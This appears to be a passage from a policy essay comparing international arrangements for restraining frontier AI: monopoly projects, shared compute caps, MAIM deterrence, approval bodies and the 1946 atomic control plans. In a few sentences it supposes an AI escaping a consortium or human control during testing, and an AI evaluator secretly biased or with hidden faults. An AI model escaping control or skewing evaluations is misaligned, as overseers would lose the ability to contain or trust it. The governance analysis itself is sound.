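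History gives some support to both sides. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project remained secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it was secret mainly from the public. The Soviet Union had several spies inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security like that at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, an AI project's key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Ord therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, since the leader would have very little time for it. His objection applies to a monopolist that counts on a long pause at the end.

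### Theft or attack

Better security could provoke an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that lead people to favour an American project: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and governments understand this and act to protect themselves. So if China can steal the project's work, it keeps pace and the United States gains little. If it can't, it has reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres that it hopes won't lead to nuclear war.

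Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid Chinese intervention, and they find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might remain secret, but its huge data centres, electricity use and many well-known researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. The same assumptions also make it harder to keep control of the AI. For the AI to defeat every military before others could catch up, its abilities would have to grow extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to find out whether their safety methods still worked.

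China would have much the same reason to fear a superintelligence built by a private American company, so the trap does not arise only with a monopoly. But a national project probably makes it worse, because it shows that the government is seeking a decisive advantage, and because strict security would tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where one attack could do more damage. The Intelsat project would instead spread its data centres over several countries, and an attack on it would also be an attack on all of them.

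Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would go that far. Superintelligence is still theoretical, many politicians regard it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they draw a comparison with the risks the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. But a monopolist is supposed to slow down at that same moment, and China would have to believe that the monopolist was slowing down.

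Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. Inspections that reduced the 20 per cent to below 10 would make it better to hold back, so they wouldn't have to be perfect. The argument depends on both governments taking the 10 per cent seriously. It also gives little reason to hold back to a government that expects AI to progress gradually and wants the economic benefits more than a military advantage.

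Belfield thinks the right owner could make the project less frightening. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, using his own judgement. The national project comes first for security but last for avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse. The allied one comes first on those three and on safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. He argues that an American president could hardly plan a surprise attack while having to persuade allies and companies to go along with it. The partnership would also produce risk assessments for its members and could show China edited versions. But a coalition that included Japan and South Korea and controlled the supply of advanced chips could look to China like a larger threat than the United States alone.

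### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang reject a single government project that seeks to dominate the world, because it would tempt rivals to act before it was too late. They expect states to threaten each other's projects, and propose using these threats as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

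If MAIM worked, it would act as a shared cap without a treaty. A national project could still end the race between American companies, but it couldn't use its monopoly to build superintelligence first. Rivals would target even a project designed to proceed slowly and safely, unless they could distinguish it from one that wasn't.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to disrupt it. Sabotage has precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The precedents for open attack on a major power are weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack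 took place.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a large project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working as developers improve their defences, leaving only the threat of firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centres. The strong security that a single project is supposed to provide would bring that situation closer.

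## Which arrangement is harder to enforce, and how long would it hold?

Anyone who wants to stop a forbidden AI project, whether by sabotage or by court order, has to find it first. This is still true under a development monopoly, because for inspectors a monopoly is a shared cap with one developer exempt.

### A cap with one exemption

To make the MAGIC consortium exclusive, Hausenloy and colleagues would limit everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, have cloud companies refuse larger ones, keep a directory of AI chips, control chip exports and lower the limit as methods improve. They also suggest a lower threshold above which national authorities would audit training runs, much like the two thresholds in MIRI's treaty. These measures don't involve the consortium's laboratory, and without it they would amount to a shared cap. MAGIC would still need the limit to avoid becoming one more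 competitor. *Taking control* also gives the consortium the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, so the same organization would both build advanced AI and enforce the restrictions on everyone else.

Intelsat for AGI would need similar enforcement, but at a higher compute limit. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country outside the project keeps its benefits only if it has "verifiably" not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Verifying this would require access to data centres in countries that chose not to join, and the draft does not specify who would have that access.

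Inspectors have to observe much the same things under either arrangement: where the large clusters of chips are, whether each is training a new model or running an existing one, how much compute each training run has used, and what researchers are working on. Under a monopoly, someone also has to know what the exempt project is building and whether it stops when it should.

### Is the exempt project as dangerous as any other?

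If nobody knows how to build a very capable AI safely, it is hard to see why one builder should be exempt from the limit. If going past the limit might be catastrophic, that applies to an international consortium too, because an AI that escapes from a consortium is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. If the limit is so low that going past it is safe, other countries will also want to do so, and there is little reason to stop them. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public, because "nobody may do this except us" sounds like a grab for power.

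Supporters can reply that the danger depends on how a builder behaves, and that a builder without rivals can afford to stop. There would also be fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project. (These figures are invented, and the real gap would probably be smaller, since developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake.)

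This is a good reply to someone who would let five companies continue, but not to someone who would let nobody continue, because a cap without exemptions reduces the 10 per cent to zero for as long as it holds.

But it may not hold for long, which is probably the best argument for an exemption. If every cap eventually fails, somebody has to use the time before then to learn how to make AI safe. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of restraint should be to allow safety research on actual AI systems. Researchers could do much of this research on existing models, which MIRI's treaty leaves in use. The case for an exemption therefore depends on how much they can learn from those models about more capable ones, which nobody knows yet.

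### Chips, training runs and research

The exemption makes little difference to finding chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply. A hidden cluster threatens a monopoly as much as a general halt. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate that in 2023 fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. Intelligence agencies could watch that many individually, but the number grows as chips become cheaper and more common.

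A monopoly could make enforcement easier by buying up the supply of chips. In Forethought's plan, only members could buy frontier chips, and the best ones might go to the project alone. But the plan would also encourage TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of essential equipment for advanced chips, to expand production. That would give inspectors more chips to track, whereas MIRI's treaty would allow governments to limit production.

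It is easier to judge whether a training run is legal under a monopoly than under a high shared cap. If five companies may each train models with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors have to tell a run of 0.9 × 10²⁷ from one of 1.1 × 10²⁷, and each company has reason to dispute the count. If only one developer may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ by anyone else is a hundred times the limit, which is too large a gap to attribute to a counting error. MIRI's treaty is just as clear without exempting any developer, because its limit is also far below the frontier. But governments may find such a low limit easier to accept if one developer is allowed to exceed it.

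The exempt project is harder to inspect than an ordinary company. No numerical limit applies to its training runs, so inspectors would have to judge whether its precautions were good enough for the next step.

Research is the hardest thing to restrain in either arrangement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could deter forbidden research within its own borders, as governments already do with chemical and biological weapons. He is much less confident that the United States could rule out a secret, state-backed effort in China to find better methods, since such work is less visible than a data centre. It helps that researchers need many chips for their experiments and that there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

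A monopoly can hire many of these people, so fewer would be tempted to work for an outsider. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would have to pay them to do something safer. But a monopoly also produces the knowledge that everyone else is supposed to lack. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and warn that if these methods became public, others could use them to make the largest models far more capable. They therefore propose barring former staff from working on similar projects and imprisoning those who reveal secrets.

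### Holding the strongest member to its word

The most powerful member of an arrangement could most easily do without it. MIRI's treaty deals with this by having the United States and China inspect each other. But both would keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty openly might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

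Intelsat for AGI has to restrain the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Enforcement decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the other members could never enforce the treaty against the United States without its consent. Forethought relies on physical protection instead. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

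A kill switch has to work against the government hosting the data centre, and that government could send soldiers to disconnect the switch. The plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders seems a better safeguard, because a government that seized the chips would not get a usable model with them. It could still use the chips to train a new model if it also had staff who knew how.

The two arrangements also differ in how quickly a defector gains an advantage. A country that breaks a low shared cap has to train a model for weeks or months before it has a better one than its rivals, and they may notice in time. A government that seized an exempt project and could decode its weights would have the world's best model the same day.

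Carlsmith suggests that members of an agreement could deliberately build their approved data centres where others could destroy them if cooperation broke down. This could support either a monopoly or a shared cap. The difficulty is persuading the strongest member to accept this vulnerability.

### States that stay out

No treaty is likely to include every country at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

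A country outside a treaty can undermine it without trying to build superintelligence. Members might secretly move forbidden research there, and a few experts who emigrated could greatly strengthen its programme. Its companies could also undercut competitors that pay for inspections, which would give companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining. MIRI describes these problems and adds that small countries may hesitate to join because of the cost of monitoring non-members.

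MIRI's proposed treaty combines inducements with penalties. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of AI services from them. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad would still risk arrest. The treaty would allow force as a last resort.

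The chip ban is the most powerful of these measures, provided China joins. Besides TSMC's factories, outsiders would need chip designs, which come mostly from American companies, and memory, which comes mostly from Korean and American companies. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be nearly impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. If China stayed out, it would continue its slow effort to copy each step of the supply chain and would have a strong incentive to speed up.

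Whether China joins may therefore matter more for enforcement than whether the arrangement has an exemption, but the exemption affects who joins. Under MIRI's treaty, a country would give up something that nobody else is allowed to have either. Under MAGIC, it would have to trust a consortium, and under Intelsat for AGI, it would have to stand back while an American-led coalition builds superintelligence. An outsider could see that last arrangement as a threat and the inspections as a way of enforcing it.

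Forethought tries to make up for this by reserving 10 per cent of the equity for countries that keep to the limit, half of it split equally and half by population. If every country except the nine founders qualified, China would get about 1 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the United States. China could buy more by joining, but 1 per cent is a small reward for giving up frontier development. Cheap access to the project's models might be worth more, but a country could train its own models on those models' answers, which would help it catch up.

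The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some idea of how much an exemption matters. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. About 190 countries have joined despite this inequality, which should encourage supporters of a monopoly. But India refused to join, objecting that the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons, and built its own. North Korea joined, withdrew and built a bomb despite heavy sanctions. The world has survived these exceptions so far, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a single exception could be fatal.

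Belfield proposes a chip agreement on the same model. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that the country regulated frontier AI properly. This condition would apply whether or not a sanctioned project existed, so the agreement could enforce a shared cap without asking countries to accept anyone's monopoly.

### What a fixed cap is worth after five years

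Even if everyone obeys a compute cap, it weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years into the treaty would produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when the treaty began. That is about half the training compute of Grok 4.

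The permission-free band in MIRI's treaty would lose its purpose even sooner. After a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could at the start. Anyone could then train a model as capable as the treaty had originally allowed under the strictest inspection, without telling the authorities.

Small clusters would also become more dangerous. The estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ assumes they run at peak speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, they need 18 days and about five years. With threefold progress each year, the same chips could match that five-year run in 67 days if they started three years later. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to five after one year, and to less than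 one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they would not want governments to monitor those even if monitoring were possible.

Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in chip performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual progress in methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold each year and about 900-fold over five years. Restrictions on chip production would probably slow the fall in prices.

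Carlsmith calculates how long a violator would take to catch up with a leading developer that has paused. He uses the same study's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. A violator with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The study's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the violator with a tenth could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

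### How fast do methods improve?

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and compares it with training compute. Leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. So even if every developer obeyed a cap on training compute, models might still improve by the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 about every two years.

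In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a faster fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with a plausible range of 2 to 200. A critic replied that the method's results ranged from about twofold a year to almost 30,000-fold, depending on the level of capability.

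Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the cost to about a third each year. A violator could therefore run more copies of a model on the same hidden chips.

The table applies several estimates of progress in training to a fixed cap. Its slowest rate comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The five-year figures assume that each rate stays constant, which is a large assumption, especially for the faster rates.

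| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Value of a capped run after five years | Time for a 10²⁴ run to match Grok 4 | Time for a violator with a tenth of the compute to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Forethought | 25 times | 9.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 243 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7,800 times | 3.5 years | 1.3 years |
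| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 100,000 times | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 3.2 million times | 2.1 years | 9 months |

The low figure rests on an argument that much of the measured progress depends on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements mattered little, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. The major exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves more compute the larger the training run. According to Forethought, it was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷.

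Under a cap, developers would not get these growing savings. Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed size, the compute needed would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. A hard cap might therefore last much longer than the usual estimate suggests, and depend less on a ban on research.

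There are reasons not to rely on this. Epoch AI notes that the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and that their results were extrapolated as far as 10²³. The experiments also left out the later stages of training. Ho suspects that much recent progress came from better data, which might help just as much under a cap. He adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. McCandlish's later statement about Anthropic's 2026 models fits that pattern.

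MIRI's high figure measures only how fast developers catch up with a model that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives two reasons why this may be faster than progress at the frontier: developers can train small models on the answers of large ones, and they know that the goal is achievable. A violator could therefore match existing models quickly, but would have no such help in going beyond them. An exempt project that continued to produce better models would provide that help, unless it kept both the models and their existence secret.

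### Lowering the cap, restricting research or staying ahead

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. To offset threefold progress a year, they would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. With tenfold progress a year, they would have to cut it to 10¹⁹, which no inspectorate could police because a single H100 could reach it in seven hours. Hausenloy and colleagues plan to lower MAGIC's threshold in this way, but they concede that a compute limit may stop working altogether as advanced models become smaller and cheaper.

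Officials would also need to know how fast to lower the limit. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. The method depends on benchmark scores, so it would miss progress in a secret laboratory.

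Restricting research would slow the progress that weakens a compute cap. If a ban halved the rate of progress, a training run at a fixed cap would achieve as much after five years as a run with 16 times the compute would today, instead of 243 times. That would make the cap much easier to maintain, but it would require monitoring researchers as well as chips. One secret group might still find an improvement much larger than the average rate suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an equally large improvement on some benchmarks. AI that can do AI research could make such discoveries more frequent.

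A ban on research is harder to sustain while training runs keep growing. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, according to Forethought, the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while the two governments tried to slow progress in methods. Forethought doubts this would work, because some improvements become more obvious as researchers get more compute. An exempt project that kept growing would face the same problem. But methods that pay off only at an enormous scale would be little use to a thief with a few hundred chips.

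The third response is to let the sanctioned project stay ahead of any violator. Suppose it has L times as much compute as the largest possible violator and equally good methods, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. If the project pauses and the violator continues, its lead lasts

log L / log a years.

A tenfold advantage would last about two years if progress were threefold a year, and one year if it were tenfold. If the project trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and no violator could exceed 10²⁴, the pause could last 6.3 years at the slower rate or 3 years at the faster one. Most of that time would come from the limit on everyone else, so even a monopolist with a large lead would depend on the inspectors. A successful theft would end the pause at once.

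Once the lead is gone, the project must either be overtaken or build something more capable. If it builds, it is racing again, against an opponent whose progress it can only guess at. A low shared cap leaves its members with a similar choice. They could still use their old frontier models, but if a violator was about to surpass those models, they would have to stop it by force or resume development themselves.

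Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, because research is hard to restrain. He would also let safety standards change if unapproved projects were catching up, since a two-year test would be little help when a violator is one year behind. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they too expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

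## Can an outside body approve the next step without merging the projects?

A permanent halt on AI development needs inspectors, but nobody has to evaluate requests to go further, because all of them are refused. If the limit on capability can ever be raised, someone has to review a developer's plans and decide whether the next step is safe enough. A government office could do this within one country. An office serving both the United States and China would need to see secrets that each country hides from the other, and Carlsmith worries that this difficulty pushes rival states towards a single project.

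### From safety case to common project

His argument has roughly six steps:

1. A halt lasting decades probably won't hold, so a limit should come with a way of approving further development.
2. Within a country, an approval body can do this without building AI. Each company submits a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that its next step is acceptably safe. The companies stay separate and go on competing.
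3. A safety case may contain secrets about a company's methods. Within one country, officials can keep these from its competitors.
4. Rival states would not trust a shared body to do the same. If some of its staff came from China or secretly worked for it, American officials would assume that China's government immediately learned everything they disclosed.
5. Leaked methods would help secret projects that run on hidden chips, so each approval would shorten the time that the limit could last.
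6. The leading country therefore has to share its methods openly, do without approvals, or join its rivals in a common project.

Carlsmith treats the last step as a tendency and allows that there may be arrangements he hasn't thought of.

Scher and colleagues would not start from approvals. They argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. An approval body could still cope with this ignorance by refusing every application until somebody produced good evidence, which would make the cap work as a halt. But this would work only if officials kept refusing under pressure from companies and governments. A halt with no approval procedure looks safer in that respect.

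Even a halt could expose some secrets. Under MIRI's treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks. These leaks would probably do less harm than the ones Carlsmith fears, because the runs would be far smaller than those at the frontier.

### Judging AI without building it

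As Carlsmith reads him, the policy writer Dean Ball seems to suggest that restraining AI development means centralising it, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that aircraft and drugs also improve through experiment, yet many companies make them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs without making any.

Drugs are probably the closer comparison, because nobody can predict from a drug's chemistry alone how it will affect people, just as nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. The FDA supervises development as well as sales. It can stop a company from starting human trials, which normally begin with a few dozen volunteers and grow only if the results are good. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence was too weak. She didn't yet know that the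 drug caused birth defects, but she could refuse because the company had to show that it was safe.

The comparison with drug and aircraft regulation is weaker for harm and evidence. Doctors can stop a drug trial that goes wrong, but if a model escaped human control during a test, ending the test might not help. Drug and aircraft regulators have also had decades of accidents to learn from and largely agree on what counts as good evidence, while there is no accepted test of whether a very capable AI will do what people intend.

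A regulator that builds nothing may also come to depend on the companies it supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and its staff didn't fully understand the plane's new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An approval body for AI could reduce this risk by placing its own evaluators inside the companies, with the kind of access Anthropic has promised to METR.

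Belfield would introduce approvals gradually. Companies would first notify the government of their frontier training runs. Later they would submit safety cases describing the expected capabilities and risks, their security measures and their testing plans. Eventually they might need permission to start a run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He expected the workload to be manageable because in 2024 only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and each did one or two a year. The American bills of late 2026 would create a regulator that could do this work.

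The regulator would also need a standard for approval. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting has dangers too. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both, he estimates that another year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations.

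On this reasoning, if the risk were 20 per cent and safety research were reducing it by two percentage points a year, the regulator should wait. If the risk were 1 per cent and falling by only 0.05 percentage points a year, the regulator should approve. The regulator would therefore have to estimate both how dangerous the next step is and how much safer another year would make it. Aviation regulators don't normally have to estimate how much safety a delay would add, and for AI even estimating the danger of the next step is mostly guesswork.

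### What an application would reveal

An approval body needs to see more or fewer secrets depending on what it has to decide. It can check a compute limit without learning much. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Evaluators can also test a finished model's behaviour without knowing how the company made it.

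Approving a training run that hasn't started is much harder, because there is no model to test. The developer has to explain what it plans to do and why it expects the result to be safe, and that explanation may well include its best ideas. Carlsmith's worry about secrets is therefore strongest for approvals before training. An approval body could ask for less information by judging only finished models, but a dangerous model might already exist by then.

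Rival states sometimes show each other commercial secrets. For example, Chinese officials review the design of a new Boeing aircraft before Chinese airlines may fly it. But Boeing gains a large market in return, and an airliner's design is worth much less to a foreign army than the methods behind a frontier model would be.

This example puts numbers on Carlsmith's fifth step. If methods improve threefold a year, a secret project with a paused leader's methods but a tenth of its compute needs about two years to catch up. If its methods are a year behind, it needs about three, but a leak of the leader's methods cuts that back to about two. With a thousandth of the compute, the leak shortens the wait from about seven years to about six. The leader loses a year of its lead in both cases, but the loss matters less if countries keep hidden projects very small.

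The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a common project wouldn't keep the secrets either. American and Chinese researchers working in the same laboratory would see each other's methods every day. A country willing to merge has already accepted the loss of secrecy that made approval seem impossible, so it could instead show its methods to an approval body and keep its own project. Merging does have attractions unrelated to secrecy, since the leader would get a share of whatever its methods helped to build, and there would be no separate official project to race against.

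It is a better reason for a coalition that leaves China out, such as Intelsat for AGI before China joined. Carlsmith notes that the problem mostly disappears if one coalition imposes limits on its rivals without giving them a say in approvals. But this would give the coalition much more power over everyone else and give its rivals more reason to resist.

### Ways around the leak

Carlsmith mentions evaluators who are more neutral as a possible solution but doesn't describe them. Countries on neither side have plenty of AI researchers who could do the job. Keeping them neutral would be harder than finding them, because each would know secrets worth billions of dollars and would still know them after leaving the job. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, so rival states have reason to be suspicious even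 of an international body.

He also suggests that AI could help with the checking. An AI evaluator could run on a sealed computer, read the whole safety case, report only "approved" or "refused", and then be wiped. The rival would learn almost nothing about the leader's methods. But both countries would have to trust the evaluator. Its builder might have trained it to favour one side, and it might have the same hidden faults as the models it was judging. Each country would therefore want to examine it closely, which it could do before the evaluator saw any secrets. This approach might work sooner for narrow questions, such as whether a developer had carried out a required test, than for the general question of whether a model is safe.

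Belfield's international agency offers a third possibility. National regulators would examine the developers in their own countries, and the agency would monitor the regulators. American and Chinese officials would each see only their own country's secrets. But each country would have to trust its rival's regulator. A government that wanted to win the race could order its regulator to approve everything, and the agency might not be able to prove this without seeing the secret evidence. The arrangement would work better if both governments feared the AI itself and needed only a check on their own companies.

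A pure halt avoids the problem by approving nothing at the frontier. Carlsmith concedes that this is simpler, and that a complete shutdown might suit many supporters of restraint. But he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a limit with no plan for lifting it. Unless a halt is permanent, it only postpones the question of who should approve the next step.

Finally, the leader could share its methods with everyone. Carlsmith expects the leader's security services to find this very hard to accept, because the country would give up its lead in methods and might regret this if cooperation broke down. But the less able a country is to keep its methods secret, the less it loses by sharing them.

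### The atomic plan of 1946

American officials faced a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. The group, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote what is now called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

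In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that inspectors could not enforce countries' promises not to make bombs if those countries ran their own atomic industries. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Good scientists wouldn't want the job, and their motive for doing it would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". As long as countries competed in dangerous work, each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

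The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous work. It would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence from the Authority, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for.

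Their other argument for ownership was that inspectors who had never built a plant might not recognise a new kind, especially if its owner was hiding it. The Authority's staff therefore had to do research and development themselves, which would give them "the power of knowledge". This is the most serious objection to an approval body that builds nothing. An AI regulator with no experience of training frontier models might miss a new training method.

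But the objection doesn't show that the regulator must own the models. It could hire people who had recently built them, watch training runs from inside the companies and run its own experiments on smaller models. That might be enough within a country, but between rival states, the access inspectors would need to be competent would also let secrets leak.

The consultants proposed that the United States release its secrets in stages: first what other countries needed to understand the plan, later what the Authority needed to run mines and plants, and finally how to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five to build a bomb. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar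 ones on theirs.

AI developers could also disclose their methods in stages, but the schedule would be harder to write. The consultants knew which facts belonged to mining, reactors and bombs, whereas one improvement in training may help with every later model. The consultants also made a mistake about which activities to license. They drew the line between safe and dangerous reactors partly on the belief that "denaturing" would make uranium and plutonium hard to use in bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing in this sense was not technically possible. The consultants included some of the best-informed scientists in the world, and an approval body for AI would have to make its judgements with a much weaker theory.

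### What Baruch changed and what the Soviet Union offered

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and agreed that it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge. The consultants wanted the Authority to do the mining and refining itself, but Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which left more room for private industry.

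Baruch also put punishment at the centre of the plan. The consultants had relied mainly on early warning, which would give other countries time to act. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and wanted to bar countries from using their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would not leave time for a long debate.

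Zaidi and Dafoe identify another change that put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. The United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process with little loss, so in effect it kept a hidden veto, while the Soviet Union would already have revealed its secrets. Carlsmith worries mainly about a leader's secrets reaching its rivals, but a country that is behind may also fear inspection, particularly if an enemy could learn from it where to attack.

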